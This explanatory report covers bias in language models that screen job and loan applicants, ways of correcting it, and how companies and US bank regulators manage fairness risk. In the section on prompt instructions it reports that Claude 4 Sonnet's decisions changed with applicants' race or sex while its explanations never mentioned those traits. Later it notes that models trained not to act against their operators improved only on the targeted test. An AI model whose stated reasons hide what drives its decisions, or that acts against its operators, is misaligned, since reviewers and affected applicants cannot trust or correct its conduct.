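The smallest gaps in the table (Gemini's by race and Gemma's by sex) are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation. None of the 13 later models had a significant pro-White gap, and that result is harder to dismiss.

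Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable gap after correction for multiple tests. When the models rated job applications from 1 to 5, those with Black-sounding names scored about 0.05 points higher, but this gap was not reliable after that correction. The order of the applications seemed to matter at least as much as the names. Being listed first among four candidates improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field, and its lending and triage tests could have missed small penalties in the rankings.

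Other results point in the opposite direction. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a recruiter, the difference averaged $899. Race had less consistent effects.

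However, the male and female versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised estimates in every case. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. The headline figures therefore overstate the effect of appearing to be a man.

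Audit results also depend on the type of answer a test asks for. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. When the models had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, nine chose the woman about 68% of the time on average, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4, refused every time. But when the models wrote freely about people in various jobs, their descriptions followed gender stereotypes. A model could therefore pass a hiring test and still write stereotyped summaries for the recruiters who make the final decision.

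The ten tests also disagreed about which models were most biased. Guey and colleagues measured the agreement between eight of them on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings) and found it was 0.07, no better than chance. Some tests had as few as 12 questions, and the researchers rebuilt all the tests instead of running the original software. Even so, an employer should not choose a supplier based on one bias score. The researchers recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting a refusal as a perfect score would reward a model for not answering.

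For interview decisions, the recent evidence mostly shows either small gaps or an advantage for women and Black applicants. This pattern does not hold for salaries or written assessments, and these studies provide little evidence about age or disability. An employer that uses one model to shortlist applicants and suggest their pay could favour women in shortlisting and men in pay.

### Correcting bias with instructions

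The simplest correction is an instruction in the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Early tests suggested that this worked well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the prompt was more like one a company would use. They tried four anti-bias instructions on IT workers' CVs with the names changed.

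With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models tested (models anyone can download and run). The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, while keeping the anti-bias instructions. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. In three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), it reached 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

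When Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, gaps of similar size remained, which suggests that this language was not the main cause. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering closed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking for reasons made some of its 18 models fairer and others less fair.

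The explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex for 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned these traits. A recruiter reviewing the explanations one at a time would have had no reason to object.

Removing names from CVs does not reliably prevent bias, because other details can act as proxies. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than their students' race, so this test alone does not establish that the models were responding to race.

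These gaps matter most to selective employers. If a model selects 61% of one group and 50% of another, the impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it selects 21% and 10%, the gap is still 11 points, but the ratio is 0.48, which fails.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly on 2026 models. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gaps, but they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with minimal prompts. Newer models may be more robust, or the shorter prompts may have hidden the bias. The original experiment was also limited because it used CVs from one field and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. An employer can find out whether its own system is biased by running paired tests with the exact prompt it uses.

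### Further training and internal edits

Further training changes the model itself, so its effects could extend to prompts that no employer has tested. Gao and colleagues think this training explains why OpenAI's models moved from favouring White applicants by 2.1 points in 2023, to favouring Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, to no clear gap in 2026. They did not test this explanation, and the models also differed in other ways. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared how five OpenAI models invent fictional people. It found that most types of bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but concluded that a new release does not guarantee improvement.

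Training can also improve a test score without fixing the wider behaviour. When Anthropic trained models on examples of not acting against their operators' wishes, the models misbehaved less on the targeted test but not in separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Jack Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's results did not concern hiring bias, but a model trained on pairs of short CVs could plausibly have the same problem, passing similar tests while still responding to race in a longer prompt.

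Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared average activations for texts about different groups and used the difference to find a "direction" associated with race, and another associated with sex. For each direction, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

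new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction.

Suppose texts about Black people average 6 along the race direction and texts about White people average 2. The edit moves a CV at 5.5 to the midpoint, 4, and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, even though the researchers found the directions using simple invented scenarios rather than the CVs. It also reduced the effect of college affiliations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

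This is the most promising evidence for any of the corrections, but it comes from one study of four older models. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that pays for access to GPT or Claude can't apply it. It also doesn't address neutral rules with an unequal effect.

### What system cards measure

AI laboratories publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The bias and integrity section of a 2026 Anthropic card covers political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and election integrity. Anthropic also included bias and integrity in its standard safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026.

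Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which means treating opposing views with equal care, and evaluates it for bias by the same standard, according to the company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* also covers political slant, as Fox News reported. These tests are useful for a chatbot that discusses elections, but they don't measure whether a model treats applicants equally.

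BBQ relates more closely to discrimination. It asks questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, the text might mention only that Maria and David applied for a loan, and the question might be which of them is bad with money. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Current models have nearly mastered this format. Guey and colleagues tested ten models on their own version of BBQ, and all ten scored within 0.01 of zero for occupational gender bias, including those that strongly favoured women when forced to choose whom to hire.

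A good BBQ score is weak evidence of how a model will screen job applicants, because the benchmark doesn't include the employer's prompt, interview threshold or mix of applicants. Laboratories can't test every use, but they could publish paired tests for common ones, with realistic prompts and separate results for selection, ranking and written summaries. Employers would still have to test their own systems.

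### When the supplier changes the model

An audit of a rented model can go out of date even if the employer changes nothing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five suppliers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini began with four models in September 2025 and made 248,400 requests over 13 months. In all 16 rounds of the main test, women received more money on average than men, and graduates of elite universities received more than other founders.

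By September 2026, suppliers had retired two of the original models, and another was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only a version of GPT-4.1 still had the same name. With the same prompts, its premium for an elite university had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which allowed for the study's use of only 36 names. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the way it ran.

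Replacing a model can also move a bias from one decision to another. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got funding, the extra amount for elite graduates fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have thought the bias had shrunk, although the average gap across all founders had more than doubled. Elite education can act as a proxy for a protected trait, although it is not one itself.

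Suppliers offer little protection against such changes. Facchini found that their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for one of the study's models, although their own policies said six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the change in its online changelog. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in an organisation's compliance documents may not be the one it is using. For example, a model audited under New York's hiring law could be replaced before the next annual audit is due.

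An employer can reduce this risk by recording the model version returned with each answer and rerunning a fixed set of paired CVs, both when the supplier announces a change and at regular intervals in case it changes the model without notice. It should also repeat the first test within a few weeks to learn how much the results normally vary. In Facchini's study, one Claude model's preference for elite graduates grew by about a quarter in five weeks under the same model name. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would let the employer decide when the model changes.

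## How do companies manage fairness risk?

An employer that repeats a paired-CV test whenever its supplier changes a model needs someone to run the test and someone who can switch the model off if the results are bad. Large companies usually assign such jobs through enterprise risk management, which uses one set of procedures for all of a company's risks, including fire and fraud. Staff identify each risk, assess how likely and serious it is, decide how to treat it, monitor it and report on it to senior managers. The board sets a risk appetite, the amount of each kind of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals.

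A company can avoid a risk, reduce it, accept it, or pass some of the cost to someone else through insurance or a contract. Passing on the cost works less well for fairness risk than for fire risk, because an insurer that can pay for a new warehouse still can't give a rejected applicant the job.

### Who does what

Many companies divide the work into three lines. The first is the business unit that uses the model, such as the recruitment department, which is responsible for the results. The second is risk and compliance staff from outside that unit who check its work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, described a similar division for US banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance advised banks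 to give their risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use.

Independent checks matter because the people who use a model notice only some of its mistakes. A recruiter will complain if a model recommends poor candidates, but never meets the good ones it rejected. The 2011 guidance warned that users seldom challenge results that benefit them, and that they may think a model is safe because its decisions look good for the bank.

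Risk staff also need to know which models exist. A model inventory lists each one with its purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff, last update and next review. To manage fairness risk, a company would add who the model affects, which groups the company has compared and the latest gaps between them. The 2011 guidance recommended a separate entry for any variation of a model that needs its own validation. This advice suits language models, because their biases can differ from one task to another.

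The company then sorts the models in its inventory into risk tiers. A model that screens job applicants gets an independent review before launch and monthly monitoring, while one that predicts how much printer paper to order might get a brief check once a year.

### A register entry for a hiring model

A risk register records what could go wrong, who is responsible and what they will do about it. An employer might write this entry for a model that scores CVs. The ratings, limits and deadlines are illustrative.

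| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Scores applicants for customer service jobs; those above a threshold get an interview |
| Possible causes | The model penalises career breaks; the mix of applicants changes; a new version behaves differently |
| Harm to applicants | Qualified people from some groups lose interviews |
| Loss to the employer | Lawsuits, missed hires, bad publicity |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
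| Independent reviewer | Head of model risk, who can suspend the model |
| Likelihood before controls | 4 out of 5 |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 for applicants, 2 out of 5 for the employer; the higher figure counts |
| Rating before controls | 4 × 4 = 16 (high) |
| Controls | Test before launch, monthly monitoring, human review of a sample of rejections |
| Rating after controls | 2 × 4 = 8 (medium) |
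| Measures | Impact ratios by race, sex and their combinations, for each job; error rates when outcomes are known |
| Amber limit | Impact ratio below 0.85: the owner explains the gap within ten working days |
| Red limit | Impact ratio below 0.80: the reviewer decides within two working days whether to suspend the model |

The ratings are only for deciding which risks to look at first. They are rough judgements, so a risk rated 16 is not twice as bad as one rated 8. The drop from 16 to 8 also depends on the controls working, so the independent reviewer should test them before accepting the lower rating.

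The red limit is based on the four-fifths rule, and the amber limit gives an early warning. Companies should use neither limit until enough people from each group have applied.

An average that looks good can make both limits ineffective. Suppose 400 people from each of two groups apply every month, and the employer installs a new version of the model at the start of March.

| | January | February | March | Whole quarter |
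|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Selected from group B | 190 | 190 | 140 | 520 |
| Impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Status | Green | Green | Red | Green |

The March gap is too large to attribute to chance, but a manager who reads only the quarterly figure sees a green rating. Averages across jobs can hide gaps in the same way. In the pymetrics study, the pooled ratio for Black applicants would also have been rated green.

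A steady gap can also go unflagged for years. If 10,000 people from each group apply in a year and the model selects half of group A, an impact ratio of 0.86 means it selects 700 fewer people from group B without triggering an alert. The register should therefore require someone to explain persistent gaps as well as sudden ones.

### What to do when the limit is crossed

Suppose the monthly report shows the red result for March. The reviewer first checks the data and then asks what changed, since the right response depends on the cause. The new version is the most obvious explanation, but the employer may also have advertised somewhere new or raised the threshold because it had fewer vacancies.

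| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | The gap is large and nobody knows the cause | Applicants wait, or recruiters make decisions that are no fairer |
| Revert to the old version | The old version does better on the March applicants | It may have the faults that the update was meant to fix |
| Change the threshold | A higher cut-off caused the gap | A lower one means more interviews, and separate ones by race or sex are generally illegal in US hiring |
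| Retrain | The model has learned a link that no longer holds | It takes time, and the new model may have a gap of its own |

In this example, the reviewer could run the old version on the March applicants the same day. If it selects about 190 people from group B, reverting is the best immediate step. If it also selects 140, the new version is not the cause and reverting would not help.

Speed matters because the model selects 60 fewer people from group B than from group A every month, so waiting for a quarterly committee meeting could affect 180 interviews. The register entry should also cover people the model has already rejected, since a fix in April won't help those who applied in March. The employer could rescore their applications and invite those it wrongly passed over. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends supporting monitoring software with teams who can respond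 to the people affected. It also advises organisations to watch for new groups that a system may treat differently, which a register written before launch could easily miss.

### The US guidance for banks

Banks have the most developed system for managing model risk, partly because US regulators described one in detail in 2011, in guidance usually called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is shorter and leaves much more for each bank to decide.

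| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including some that rely on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
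| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Anyone able to do it rigorously; structure matters less |
| Staff who override the model | Banks should track how often and why | Not covered |

The central idea in both versions is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, these people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to make others listen. A junior analyst who needs the head of lending's permission to report a fairness gap can't provide effective challenge.

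Banks also use outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. This can catch unfair treatment only if the bank splits the results by group. Suppose 80% of a bank's borrowers belong to group A and 20% to group B. The model predicts that 5% of group A and 10% of group B will default, but 6% of each group actually defaults. Across all borrowers, the predicted and actual rates are both 6%, so the model looks accurate even though it overstates the risk of lending to group B. SR 26-2 does not call for a comparison by group.

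Under the guidance on monitoring, a bank should check whether a model still works as expected when the bank's clients, products or market change. If it doesn't, the bank might rebuild the model or add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. It's a pity that the guidance no longer covers overrides, because loan officers' exceptions can also create disparities.

SR 26-2 also covers models that banks buy. A vendor may refuse to hand over its code or data, but the bank should still learn how the model works, validate it and compare its predictions with real outcomes. The 2011 version set higher expectations for what banks should get from the vendor, including test results, known limitations and evidence of how the vendor developed the product. It also called for banks to have a plan in case the model became unavailable.

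None of this is binding. SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Orrick also reports that the old guidance led banks to invest heavily in validation and documentation, and that the industry complained that examiners applied it too rigidly. Voluntary guidance can therefore change what banks do, but probably less when regulators promise not to criticise those that ignore it.

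### Does the guidance mention discrimination?

Neither version names discrimination against people as a model risk. The 2011 text uses the word "discriminatory" only in the phrase "discriminatory power", a statistical term for how well a model separates good risks from bad ones.

Documents that examiners used alongside it did address discrimination. A 1997 OCC bulletin warned about credit-scoring models with inputs that might have a disparate impact. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, listed disparate impact on borrowers as a source of legal and reputational risk. It noted that inputs that seem harmless separately can have unintended effects in combination, and recommended checking that AI gives "sound, fair, and unbiased results". In November 2022, a senior OCC official was still urging lenders to adopt model governance that "appropriately prioritizes fairness",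 according to regreport.info's *OCC’s top supervisor notes agency’s focus on ‘elevating fairness’* (2022).

Regulators have since removed most of this. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew both the 1997 bulletin and the 2021 handbook. In July 2025, the agency had already removed every reference to disparate impact from its separate handbook for fair lending examinations, the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023). Fairness could also count as a risk to the bank through its reputation, but the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a note now attached to its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a June 2026 notice that removes references to reputational risk from bank supervision.

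Banks must obey laws against lending discrimination, and many have compliance staff who check for violations. But a model may go untested for discrimination if its validators assume that compliance staff have done the testing, while compliance staff assume that a validated model is sound for everyone.

The new definitions can also lead banks to oversee models that affect many people less closely. Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how closely to oversee a model partly by its "exposure", which it might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. For example, one model might cover $2 billion of loans to 400 property companies, and another $100 million of loans to 100,000 people who borrowed $1,000 each. The first portfolio is 20 times as large, but the second model affects 250 times as many borrowers. Portfolio size also leaves out everyone the bank refused. A model that wrongly rejected half of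 its good applicants would have a smaller portfolio and so look less important.

Fixed rules pose a similar problem. A rule that rejects anyone with less than two years at their current address is too simple to count as a model, but it could exclude one group far more often than another. To manage fairness risk, a bank should therefore list every tool that affects who gets a loan, however simple.

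### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and "agentic" AI, which can take actions by itself. The stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's ordinary risk management should still guide how it controls them. But if a lender used a traditional model to score applicants and a language model to summarise their documents for a loan officer, SR 26-2 would cover only the scoring model.

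The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published in November, partly fills this gap. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, following an executive order. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, including those that help make credit decisions. Banks should manage AI's effects on existing risks, such as compliance and credit risk, but do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

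In one respect, this framework suits fairness risk better than SR 26-2, because it suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The factors include whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of its advice concerns what a bank "may" do.

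Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them smaller than the banks SR 26-2 is aimed at.

### Frameworks for other companies

Outside banking, companies often use the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both are voluntary, though a customer can require either one in a contract.

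NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups risk management into four functions, which are "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (understand the system and whom it affects), "measure" and "manage". Unlike SR 26-2, the framework treats harm to people as a risk in its own right. It lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the features of trustworthy AI, but does not set a maximum fairness gap. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

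ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for the system a company uses to manage its AI. The standard requires the company to assess risks, choose controls, and consider how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. The company must also check its own performance and correct problems. An outside body can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so an employer can hold one while its hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.6, if it has followed its own process for dealing with the gap. A buyer who wants to know whether the model treats applicants equally also needs to see the model's results.

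For the hiring model, the NIST framework would help the employer think of harms it might have left out of the register, and ISO/IEC 42001 would require the employer to keep the process going after the person who wrote the entry left. The employer would have to choose the limits of 0.85 and 0.80 itself under either one.

### Vendors and insurers

Companies seldom publish their risk registers, so outsiders mostly learn how they manage fairness risk when that management fails or when a company gives them access. Risk management has been uneven in the cases they have seen. The city of Rotterdam never tested its welfare-fraud model for bias, while Meta met numerical limits on its housing advertisements once a settlement imposed them.

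A company that rents a model depends on its vendor contract for much of this control. To carry out the register entry above, the employer would need the vendor to supply scores and version numbers for the employer's applicants, give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available for a while. The employer would also need permission to have an auditor test the system. These terms may be hard to get, since none of the language model suppliers in Facchini's study guaranteed a stable model.

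A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to pay some of the employer's legal costs. This can weaken the employer's reason to look for a gap. The vendor may also be unable to pay much if hundreds of clients face claims over the same model at once.

Employers often buy employment practices insurance, which typically covers discrimination claims, but whether a policy pays when software made the decision depends on its wording. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. These findings are not specific to discrimination, and the growth is measured from a low starting point, because there can't have been many such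 lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The findings give employers a reason to read their policies carefully, but they are not evidence that insurers generally refuse to pay claims over biased hiring models.

Insurers could in principle make hiring fairer by charging less to employers that test their models, as they do for building owners who install sprinklers. They would need to know how much testing reduces claims, but they have little to base an estimate on because so few cases over hiring software have reached a verdict so far.

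### Whose risk is it?

Critics object that this approach protects the company before the people its models affect. The 2011 guidance described model risk as "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole", but a model that wrongly refuses people mortgages harms those people too. In July 2021, civil rights and consumer groups asked US regulators to widen the definition. Their letter, the Lawyers' Committee's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that model risk should include discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as the bank's financial losses. Regulators instead narrowed the definition in 2026.

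The objection matters in practice because a company that counts only its own losses can sensibly decide to leave a harmful model alone. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 200 qualified people from one group each year, and each loses $5,000 in pay before finding other work. Together they lose $1 million a year. The employer estimates a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $2 million, which is an expected loss of $40,000 a year. If fixing the model costs $100,000 a year, the employer saves money by accepting the risk.

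If the chance of a lawsuit were 10%, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the employer would fix the model. This kind of risk management therefore protects people only as well as the law does. When federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact cases, the expected loss in the company's risk register falls, even though rejected applicants are harmed just as much.

Defenders of risk registers say they at least give someone the duty and the power to act. Many companies have published principles that promise fair AI without saying who must do what when a model falls short. A register names the person who has to explain the shortfall, sets a deadline and lets a reviewer suspend the model. It also leaves a record for auditors, regulators or courts to examine later. But that record can discourage a company from looking closely for problems, since a documented gap that nobody fixed would help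 the other side in a lawsuit.

The defenders are right that model risk management can address fairness risk, but the critics are right that companies leave needed checks out of it. The civil rights groups wanted banks to extend it to cover discrimination testing throughout a model's life, a search for less discriminatory alternatives, and assessments by people independent of the model's developers. Most of this would fit into an existing system.

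The simplest change is to rate harm to people separately from loss to the company and use the higher rating, as in the register above. If the employer had counted only its own losses, the severity would have been 2 instead of 4. The rating before controls would have been 8, which is medium, and the model might have been deployed without an independent review.
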